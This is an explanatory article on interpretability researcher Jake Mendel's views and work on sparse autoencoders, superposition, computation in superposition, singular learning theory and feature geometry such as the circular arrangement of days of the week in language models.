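# Jake Mendel on the limits of sparse autoencoders and where interpretability research should go

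## Sparse autoencoders, superposition and Jake Mendel's part in the debate

Jake Mendel is a grantmaker in AI safety who was an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, until late 2024. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. In 2023 and 2024 much of the field relied on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a network's internal state into a short list of components, many of which a person can name. Mendel argued that even a perfect list would leave out structure that the network probably uses in its computation.

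### Activations, weights and features

A neural network takes in text or an image as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and they change from input to input. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations, so each input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. All the trained network's weights, written as one list, are a single point in a much larger space called parameter space.

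Mechanistic interpretability, the branch Mendel worked in, tries to break a network into parts that are easier to understand than the whole. Neurons are an obvious but poor choice of part, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one fires, it is hard to tell what the network has detected.

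So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a variable that the network represents or computes with, such as "this text is in Arabic script". The word has never had a settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and said they were not overly attached to the one they used. But most of the field assumed that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have values x₁ and x₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the layer's activation vector is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂, plus a similar term for every other active feature.

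### The superposition hypothesis

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis says that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

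Five features in a plane show how this can work. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced at equal angles around a circle. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of how active that feature is. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings in order around the circle are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU sets every reading to zero except feature 1's, which becomes 0.69 and can be rescaled to 1.

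If features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout is only 0.19 for each of them but 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. After the subtraction and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, so the answer is wrong. Sparsity makes this tolerable. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the rest, then some feature is active on about one input in twenty, but two non-neighbours are active together on only about one in two thousand. The plane holds five features instead of two, and the readout is badly wrong on roughly 1% of the inputs where any feature is active.

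Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn arrangements like this through training alone. They trained small networks to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated shapes. These were toy models, trained on synthetic data so that the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

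In high dimensions, a network can represent far more features than it has neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that representing m features can take as few as about log m neurons, whereas computing m new features takes at least on the order of √(m log m). Elhage and colleagues dealt mostly with representing features, while Mendel did much of his theoretical work on computation in superposition.

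### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition hides the features, one remedy is to build networks without it. Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on this but gave it up, because training can favour neurons that respond to more than one situation even when there is no superposition. For example, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

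The alternative is to leave the network as it is and untangle its activations afterwards. An SAE is a second, much simpler network trained for that purpose. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of feature values f:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a table of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

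x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and together the directions form the dictionary. It usually has many more entries than the space has dimensions. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises use of the dictionary, with a weight set by λ. Without the second term, training would not push the SAE to use few directions.

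Suppose a three-dimensional space, with b = 0 and λ = 0.2, has a dictionary of four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first three directions reproduce the activation vector x = (1.3, 1.6, 1.0) exactly, with values 1.3, 1.6 and 1.0, at a loss of 0.2 × 3.9 = 0.78. Twice the fourth direction plus once the third gives (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), at a loss of 0.61, made up of 0.01 for the inaccuracy and 0.2 × 3 = 0.60 for the two active features. Adding 0.1 of the first direction would make the copy exact but raise the loss to 0.62, so training favours the two-direction reconstruction despite its small error.

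That leftover, (0.1, 0, 0), is the reconstruction error, the part of an activation vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. The number of active features, here two, is called L0. A researcher can usually reduce the error by accepting a higher L0.

An SAE encoder is deliberately simple. It is one linear step followed by a ReLU, which makes it about as powerful as the network layers it describes. Finding the sparsest exact description of a vector is, in general, computationally intractable, and Bricken and colleagues worried that more powerful methods would recover features the model itself cannot access.

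### The hope for a list of true variables

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. The feature they studied most carefully responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching feature (correlation 0.91).

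Results like these made it reasonable to hope that an SAE might recover the variables the model actually uses, rather than just a handy summary. A complete list of those variables would let people watch for a worrying one, change it and predict the effect. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features, but they conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features".

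As a control, Bricken and colleagues also trained an SAE on a model whose weights they had shuffled at random. It yielded many features for single words and others that they could not make sense of, so the richer features from the original model must depend partly on what that model learned. This does not show that the model computes with exactly these directions. The one-layer model was also an easier case, because each feature acts almost linearly on the output. They acknowledged that this might make their results less likely to hold for deeper models.

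Reconstruction error was one problem with SAEs from the beginning. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's copy, a dictionary of 4,096 directions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one of 131,072 directions preserved 94.5%. They warned against reading much into such percentages because they expected each further gain to require more and more features.

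The other was feature splitting, in which one SAE feature divides into several narrower ones when the dictionary grows. A dictionary of 512 directions had one feature for base64, a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and the third, which puzzled the researchers at first, to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more. The result doesn't show where the splitting ends. The hopeful reading is that the larger dictionaries were closing in on the true features, but if splitting has no natural end, then the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, determines what counts as a variable.

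SAEs became popular before the questions about them were answered. In August 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team remarked in a personal post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, on how much of the field's attention had gone into extracting features. The following January, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) still called sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, the most popular approach to breaking networks into mechanisms. But they also listed its problems, including large reconstruction errors, the apparent lack of a canonical set of units, and a failure to explain feature geometry (how the feature directions are placed relative to one another). They cited Mendel for the last of these.

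### Mendel's career and the record of his views

Mendel took a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in mathematics at Cambridge. He also did independent research in AI safety and worked on pandemic modelling, according to *Jake Mendel*, an older Open Philanthropy staff page. He was a research scientist at Apollo before he joined Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, in November 2024 as a program associate in technical AI safety. The funder has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its current staff page, also titled *Jake Mendel*, lists him as Senior Program Officer, Short Timelines Special Projects. According to a Coefficient Giving hiring notice, that team is new and will start projects suited to a world in which AI matches human abilities soon.

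Most of his public writing is on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers post. His author page there, under the name jake_mendel, lists thirteen posts between January 2024 and November 2025. Ten have co-authors, and one of the other three is just a container for short notes. The main items, including one paper published elsewhere, are these:

- January 2024: *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, with Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni
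- February 2024: *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, with Hänni and a co-author who posts as RP
- May 2024: *The Local Interaction Basis*, with ten others
- June 2024: *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, alone
- August 2024: Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*
- October 2024: *Circuits in Superposition*, with Lucius Bushnaq
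- January 2025: *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, with Dan Braun, Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim and Lee Sharkey
- February 2025: *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI safety*, with Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro
- November 2025: *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, alone

The June 2024 post is the best evidence of Mendel's own views on SAEs because it is long, he wrote it alone, and he stated how confident he was in it. He was "decently confident" that the ideas point the right way, but said he had not made his best case for some of them, especially his preferences among research approaches. In a later review, Scherlis judged that the post had held up pretty well and added that SAEs were still popular, though they had lost some followers. Mendel's other solo post, from November 2025, is about the grantmaker's job. In it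 he recalls spending most of his research years on "wacky theory math ideas" and says he plans no further papers under his name for the foreseeable future.

His forum comments are also his own words, but many are first reactions. In one of them, collected in *All of jake_mendel's Comments + Replies*, he reads a puzzling result about SAE errors as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs, and says he has thought about it for less than ten minutes. In another, he makes a point about how to detect a feature, then adds that it may not hold. The comments show which way he leaned and which objections he took seriously, but they are weak evidence of a settled position.

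Joint papers need more care as evidence of Mendel's views, including the one on parameter decomposition (splitting a network's weights into simple components). According to its contributions statement, Mendel and Heimersheim tried to find flaws in the central idea. Mendel also gave input on one part of the training objective and built a test model by hand, but he is not credited with writing. Sharkey wrote most of the introduction, so the list of complaints against SAEs that cites Mendel is mainly Sharkey's account of the field. Mendel's name on the paper is fair evidence that he thought the approach worth pursuing, but much weaker evidence that he agreed with any particular sentence in it. The work continued after he left research, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends it to language models.

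The February 2025 funding guide has three named authors and was written for an employer. It was published alongside a call that offered $40 million across 21 research areas. In a comment on Mendel's November 2025 post, a colleague credits him with contributions to the parts on interpretability and theory. His influence is most likely to show in those parts, though the guide also had to represent the funder.

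## Theories of how networks learn and compute, 2023 to mid-2024

Mendel worked on two basic questions in this period: why training finds the networks it does, and how a network could compute with features in superposition. His fullest statement on the first is a long comment about singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. He was replying to Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (19 November 2023), and he agreed with about half of it.

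### Parameter volume and the learning coefficient

SLT starts from how much of parameter space has close to the lowest possible loss. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −½ and ½, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, with area πε. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight has no effect, and the settings with loss below ε form a strip of length 1 and width 2√ε. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the disc's area shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.031 to 0.00031, while the strip's area shrinks only tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02.

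Near a good setting, the volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. The disc has λ = 1 and the strip has λ = ½. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in k weights has λ = k/2, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. This number can be fractional. For example, a loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = ¾, or one and a half effective parameters.

SLT treats training as Bayesian updating, in which a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and reweights them as data arrive. After n examples, the weight on a region is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is the lowest average loss in the region. If two regions fit equally well and have λ = ½ and λ = 1, then after 10,000 examples the weight on the first has grown by a factor of 100 relative to the second. Bayesian learning therefore increasingly favours settings with few effective parameters.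 This does not by itself show that such settings compute simple functions, or that this is why neural networks generalise, meaning that they do well on data they have not seen.

Skalse disputed that last step. He built a model with 15 weights that fits fourth-degree polynomials. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two weights, and so on down to the constant term, a product of five. Given the single data point (1, 1), the natural guess is f(x) = 1. But f(x) = x⁴ leaves more weights free to move without changing the function, so he concluded that SLT favours it. Strictly, λ is 5/2 whether the target is 1 or x⁴, and x⁴ has the larger volume only because of extra powers of log(1/ε). His point still holds, since x⁴ is the more complicated function. He conceded that the example was artificial and cherry-picked.

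His own explanation was that a random draw of a network's weights produces a function f with probability of about 2^(−K(f)), and that training behaves roughly like picking at random among the weight settings that fit the data. K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

Mendel agreed that SLT does not explain why networks favour simple functions so strongly, but he thought Skalse had not explained it either. His argument begins with an inequality:

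K(f) ≤ ℓ(M) + ℓ(f|M) + O(1)

One way to specify f is to describe the map M from parameters to functions, which takes ℓ(M) bits, and then identify the region of parameter space that produces f, which takes ℓ(f|M) bits. Each bit used to identify the region halves the space, so a region that fills 1/1,024 of it takes 10 bits. Suppose the shortest program for f is 1,000 bits long and the map takes 200 bits to describe. Ignoring the constant, identifying the region must take at least 800 bits, so f can fill at most 2^(−800) of the space. A simple map must therefore assign a very small fraction of parameter space to any complex function.

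This does not set neural networks apart, because polynomial fitting also uses a simple map and often generalises badly. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a simple function may fill a large region but need not. Models differ in how many simple functions do not fill a large region, and Mendel called these functions "blind spots". Neural networks have some too. For example, a feedforward network cannot easily express a simple function that involves a loop. In Mendel's view, a theory needs to explain why neural networks have fewer blind spots than other models, or less harmful ones.

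Mendel did not think SLT explained why neural networks do better than other models, but he valued it as a way to estimate the volume of parameter space that a function occupies. Specifying a parameter setting with loss below ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant. Cutting ε to a quarter adds two bits for the disc and one for the strip.

He was also unsure how to count the bits, and asked in a footnote whether it should take the same number to get into a single square as into a hundred small, scattered ones. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, made the related point to Skalse in the same thread that the coefficient λ measures how many further bits it takes to improve an already good setting, while the region's total volume enters the theory's main formula only as a constant. A hundred separate discs have a hundred times the volume of one disc but the same λ. So λ is a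 good guide to volume only when ε is very small, which makes it less useful for Mendel's purpose than his comment suggests.

On the larger question, Murfet nearly agreed with both of them. He thought SLT nearly settled how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but not why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. Proponents have sometimes made stronger claims since. The summary of Jesse Hoogland's talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), for example, credits SLT with explaining why networks generalise. Dmitry Vaintrob, Mendel's co-author on superposition, raises a different worry in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theory is exact given enough data, but warns that its errors on a finite dataset could be enormous for models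 with so many parameters.

### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

Mendel put far more work into computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more functions of sparse features than it has neurons, while tolerating small errors. He and Kaarel Hänni posed a task that requires computing new features, and Vaintrob found the first construction that solved it. Mendel led the writing of their January 2024 post, and Lawrence Chan joined them to turn part of it into the August paper.

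In this task, the network receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s on at once, and must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues count an AND as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons, plus a constant, comes within ε of the right answer on every allowed input. This standard is strict because an error of ¼ can be achieved without any neurons: ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼ is never off by more than that. But this sum is linear, and further linear steps produce only more linear sums, so a network that used such sums in place of ANDs could compute only linear functions of its inputs.

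The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is exactly the AND of x₁ and x₂. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 499,500 neurons. The superposed solution connects each neuron to a random set of inputs. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₅ − 1) outputs 0 if at most one of its three inputs is on, 1 if exactly two are on, and 2 if all three are on, so an output of 1 doesn't identify which pair is on.

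Averaging the outputs of several neurons identifies which pair of inputs was on. If four neurons all take x₁ and x₂, and each also takes a different third input (x₅, x₈, x₁₁ or x₁₄), the average of their outputs gives the AND of x₁ and x₂.

| Inputs that are on | Outputs of the four neurons | Average | Correct AND of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₅ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
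| x₁, x₅, x₈ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₅ | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

The first of these neurons also helps to compute the AND of x₁ and x₅ and the AND of x₂ and x₅, each time in a different group. Sharing neurons in this way reduces the number needed. The errors in the table are large because four neurons are too few. In the full construction, each input feeds each of the d neurons with probability log²m/√d. A given pair then shares about log⁴m neurons, and any third input reaches only a fraction log²m/√d of those. As d grows, this fraction shrinks towards zero, and so does the error.

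If the inputs arrive on separate wires, d need only grow as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the paper's headline figure is about m^(2/3) neurons, up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs that is 100 neurons for 499,500 ANDs. (The paper's theorem for a single layer gives an even lower count, about √m, but m^(2/3) is the width at which layers can be stacked.)

The logarithmic factors are large. For inputs on separate wires, the proof sets d at about log⁸m/ε². With natural logarithms, m = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and the unstated constant taken as 1, that is over 500 million neurons, a thousand times more than using one neuron per pair of inputs. The construction needs fewer neurons than that simpler method only above several hundred thousand inputs. When a reader of the January post asked about realistic sizes, Mendel replied that the algorithms were "hand constructed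 with their asymptotic efficiency in mind", with no guarantee that they perform well at any finite size. He expected real networks to do something messier and possibly much more efficient, and made no prediction about the size of their errors.

One of Mendel's own contributions to the work was about how to score an answer. Suppose the correct output has a single 1 among 499,500 entries, and a network gets every entry right to within 0.01. Its total squared error could be as high as 50. A network that outputs only zeros has a squared error of 1, even though it misses the one entry that matters. A useless answer can therefore have a lower squared error than a nearly perfect one. Squared error is also the usual measure of an SAE's reconstruction. Mendel preferred to limit the worst error on any single entry. When he and his co-authors trained networks on the task, they had to give extra weight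 to the entries that should be 1, to stop the networks from outputting only zeros.

### Would a trained network do this?

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Hänni and colleagues tried to go further by proving that random weights also work if each input has its own coordinate and the layer is wide enough. Their readout for the AND of two inputs adds the activations of neurons to which both inputs connect with the same sign and subtracts the activations of those to which they connect with opposite signs. If at most one of the two inputs is on, the sums cancel on average. If both are on, the same-sign neurons are pushed further in a positive or negative direction, the ReLU keeps only the positive values, and the total is above zero.

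Mendel had reported an experiment on this before the proof existed. He and his co-authors trained a narrow one-layer network to compute the ANDs, then replaced its first layer with frozen random weights and trained only the final read-offs. The errors were about as small as before. He called the evidence weak because they did not yet know how small the errors had to be for the network to count as having learned the task.

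If the result carries over to real networks, a version of the construction would be there from the start, so training would not need to discover it. But a researcher who read some combination of features out of a layer would then learn little about whether the network uses that combination.

The January post extended the idea to attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to draw information from. A head can do this by checking for particular pairs of features, one at the current word and one at an earlier word. Without superposition, it can check at most as many arbitrary pairs as its internal width, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. With superposition, the limit is roughly that width times the width of the model's main activation vector, or 64 × 768 = 49,152 pairs, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Mendel thought this account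 made most sense when a head attends only to the best-matching positions.

### Error correction and deeper circuits

A network that can compute ANDs in one layer can easily compute other logical functions too. For example, the exclusive OR of two inputs is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂). Longer computations need several layers, each using the results of the one before, and small errors can then grow exponentially with depth.

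A reader of the January post pointed out another problem. The argument treated interference between features as random noise that averages out, but a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so features computed by one ReLU layer tend to interfere in the same direction. After discussing it, the reader and Mendel concluded that adjusting the constants would help but would probably not remove the problem for ANDs that share an input.

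The August paper limits the growth of errors by inserting a cleaning layer after each computing layer. The cleaning layer reads every feature and writes each active one into its own random set of neurons, as +1 in some and −1 in others. It then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. A neuron at 1.2 becomes 1, and one at −0.15 becomes 0. Rounding removes any error smaller than a third. Some errors remain where several active features share a neuron, but sparsity makes this rare. Because the signs are random, the features' contributions to a neuron no longer all have the same sign.

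In a network of width d, the cleaning layer works as long as there are at most about d^1.5 features. Hänni and colleagues proved that such a network can emulate a circuit of AND-like gates about d^1.5 wide if it alternates computing and cleaning layers. The network needs two layers for each layer of the circuit, whose depth can be any polynomial in its width. For example, a network 10,000 neurons wide could in principle emulate a circuit a million gates wide.

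That holds only if very few gates are on at once at every layer of the circuit. The required width is m^(2/3) × s², up to logarithmic factors, where m is the circuit's width in gates and s is the maximum number of gates on at once in any layer. If ten gates can be on together, s² is 100, and a circuit a million gates wide needs a network a million neurons wide, which saves nothing. The network is narrower than the circuit only when m is larger than s⁶. The theorem is best read as a proof that long computations can stay in superposition throughout, which had been in doubt. A self-described critic of the idea of superposition commented on the January post that it had changed his mind.

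There is a little evidence of error correction in a real model. Stefan Heimersheim and Mendel found that activation vectors in GPT-2 small sit on plateaus, where changing a vector slightly hardly changes the model's output. A network that rounds away small errors would behave like this. Hänni and colleagues reasonably describe the finding as weak evidence, since a plateau shows that something absorbs small changes but not what does. They also allow that real features may take more than two values or may not be sparse, and that their whole way of looking at computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

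### The Local Interaction Basis

In May 2024 Mendel and colleagues at Apollo published two papers that started from trained networks instead of hand-built ones. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* presented the theory, which started from an idea in singular learning theory (SLT). Many directions in parameter space are degenerate, meaning that moving along them leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation a. They contribute w₁a + w₂a to the next layer, so only the sum of the weights matters, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Interpreting w₁ and w₂ separately therefore means studying a difference that doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

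The paper identifies three sources of such freedom: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs. A gradient here is the rate at which a later quantity changes as an earlier one changes. Mendel and his co-authors proposed describing a network in a way that does not depend on these freedoms, and expected that description to be easier to interpret.

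*The Local Interaction Basis* put a version of this into practice. For each layer, the method discards directions in activation space along which the activations do not vary. It then measures how strongly the next layer responds to small changes in each remaining direction, and rotates the axes to align with the strongest responses. It drops directions that do not affect the next layer and scales the rest by their importance to later computation. The output is a graph of features in successive layers, with links showing how much each feature affects those in the next layer.

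The Local Interaction Basis differs from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. If one direction in a layer varies a lot but has no effect on the next layer, and another varies little but determines everything that follows, PCA ranks the useless direction first, while the Local Interaction Basis removes it. An SAE trained only to reproduce activations can fail in the same way as PCA, because it is also rewarded for capturing variation whether or not anything later depends on it.

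In small models trained on either modular addition (clock-style arithmetic) or CIFAR-10 (a set of small labelled photographs), the method found features that mattered more to later computation than PCA's did, with fewer links between them. In language models it did not substantially improve interpretability or the sparsity of the links, and the team concluded that it was not applicable to large language models in its current form. The method finds a basis, which cannot have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so if language models hold many more features than that, as the superposition hypothesis claims, it could not have separated them all.

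## The argument that sparse autoencoders leave structure unexplained, from 2024

Mendel's early reaction to the errors SAEs make was cautiously favourable. In the spring of 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 small with an SAE's copies of them, and separately with random vectors equally far from the originals. In the model's main activation vector, the SAE's copies changed the next-word predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because an SAE that made random errors should change the predictions no more than the random vectors did.

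### SAE errors and activation plateaus

Mendel replied that an SAE with the right directions might produce this result. In his theory of computation in superposition, later layers project an activation vector onto many directions and ignore small readings as interference. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activation vectors, so a random change of length 1 typically alters the reading on any one direction by about 0.04. A change of the same length along a feature's direction alters that feature's reading by 1. If later layers ignore readings below, say, 0.2, the random change does almost nothing, while the change along the feature's direction can switch the feature on. An SAE that had found the true directions but got their values slightly wrong would make errors along those directions.

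He proposed a test that changes the SAE's feature values slightly, keeps the number of active features the same, and compares the effect with that of a random change of equal size to the SAE's output. If the SAE's feature directions are real, changing the feature values should disturb the model more. Gurnee liked the argument but thought the truth was more complicated, because some of the SAE's reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector and others did far more. Mendel himself noted that his explanation applied to an SAE with perfect directions and imperfect values, and he was less sure what to expect when training has to find both at once.

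That July, Stefan Heimersheim looked for the error correction that this account requires in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). He ran the experiments and wrote them up, crediting Mendel with substantial inspiration and advice. He took activation vectors from an early layer of GPT-2 small, pushed them in random directions, and measured the change in the model's predictions. When he started from a vector produced by real text, the predictions stayed on a plateau, changing little until the vector had turned by about 40°. Artificial vectors, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, showed no plateau. In a second experiment, pushing a real vector towards another real vector changed the predictions sooner than pushing it towards an artificial one. Heimersheim took this as a sign that the model is most sensitive along feature directions, since two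 real vectors should differ in only a few hundred features.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) soon weakened the second result. It pointed out that moving towards another vector also means subtracting the original one, which has a large effect by itself. To avoid this, Lee and Heimersheim moved along the difference between two unrelated vectors. Differences between real vectors then had hardly more effect than differences between artificial ones. They also reran Gurnee's comparison with these new directions, which reflect that activations vary much more along some directions than others. The SAE's errors no longer looked pathological, although how well they matched the new directions varied by layer.

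This removes much of the puzzle Mendel was trying to explain. It also counts somewhat against his explanation, which predicts that a change concentrated on a few true features should stand out from a random change with the same covariance. The evidence for plateaus still holds, but Heimersheim acknowledged that they might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on unnatural inputs. Their link to features was still unproven in October 2025, when *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* offered an account of where in the network they arise.

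### Rebuilding an activation space from its description

In June 2024 Mendel raised an objection that doesn't depend on errors. In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, he proposed judging an explanation by what another person can do with it. If I understand an activation space, I should be able to describe it to you in concepts we both understand, and you should then be able to build a space that works as well as the original, even if it isn't identical.

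Mendel assumed an SAE that did everything its supporters could hope for, including perfect reconstruction and accurate descriptions of its features. Suppose it has found 100 million features. The resulting explanation would describe each feature and treat every activation vector as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The superposition hypothesis implies that any nearly orthogonal arrangement of these directions will do, perhaps with some allowance for correlations between features. Mendel argued that a space rebuilt from this explanation would contain less information than the original and be less usable by the model, because the placement of the directions matters.

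Mendel regarded it as cheating to supply the placement too by including the SAE's decoder matrix, which lists every direction. The matrix is a huge table of numbers that nobody understands. The network's own weights would also let you rebuild the space, so if they don't count as an explanation, the matrix shouldn't either.

### Seven days on a circle

His main example came from an early version of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025). They grouped SAE features with similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, a larger language model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. Mendel stressed the order because superposition can accommodate related features that sit close together, but does not explain why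 Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday.

An idealised version shows what the order is good for. Put seven arrows of length 1 in a plane, 51.4° apart, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, days two apart −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. "Add one day" is now a single rotation by 51.4°:

(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

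It takes Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Sunday back to Monday. "Add three days" is the same rotation applied three times.

If we swap the labels on Tuesday and Thursday, the list of features stays the same and each fires on the same text as before. Each also still has two neighbours at 0.62, two at −0.22 and two at −0.90, so the total interference doesn't change. But the rotation that used to add one day now takes Monday to Thursday, and no other single rotation adds one day. Of the 5,040 ways to assign seven days to seven positions, a rotation can add one day only in the 42 where each day sits a fixed number of places on from the last. In the others, a network could still learn "the day after Monday is Tuesday" and six similar facts separately, but it couldn't use one rotation for all seven.

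Engels and colleagues found evidence that models use this shortcut. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on the circles to answer questions that require adding days or months, and intervening on the circles supported the view that they are the basic units of the computation. This makes the example much stronger than a plot alone would. The real circles are less tidy than the idealised one. Engels and colleagues described the overall shape as closer to a cone, because the distance from the centre varies with how strongly the feature is active. Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 SAEs they used, also pointed out that these day features often fire on several days with different strengths. He found that the order of the days is visible in the SAE's directions alone, but much less clearly than in the rebuilt activations.

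### How common is the structure?

Mendel thought feature geometry probably matters in general, though two circles aren't enough to show this. He reasoned that researchers had found the circles by looking where it was easiest to look. A circle is visible in a two-dimensional plot, and interpretability researchers already knew that small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic use circles. Structure spread over more dimensions would be harder to notice.

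He also gave two broader kinds of evidence. UMAP, a technique for flattening high-dimensional points into a map that keeps neighbours together, produces rich maps that group SAE features with related meanings. He argued that these maps should look like random noise if the feature descriptions had captured everything important. Feature splitting, in which narrow features replace a broad one, also suggests that position depends on meaning, since the narrow features tend to point in similar directions. He doubted that the next generation of SAEs would remove either pattern. Both patterns show that the placement of features is far from random, but unlike the interventions on the circles, they don't show that the model uses this placement in its computation.

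One of the circle paper's authors replied to the post with the results of a wider search. The team had plotted 500 groups of GPT-2 features and looked at about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. Most showed nothing obviously interesting, and in Mistral only the days and months clearly stood out. He agreed that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal features was wrong, but said interesting geometry hadn't seemed to be everywhere. He added that the method might have missed some.

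Another reader pressed this last point, arguing that people looking at two-dimensional slices will tend to find two-dimensional shapes and may mistake a slice of something more complicated for a circle. A third reader thought the repeated circles needed less explaining than Mendel supposed, because a circle is essentially the only non-trivial way to represent this kind of arithmetic. Visual bias is a good reason not to treat the failed search as decisive, but it is not evidence that hidden structure exists. Mendel's claim that such structure is everywhere goes well beyond his examples.

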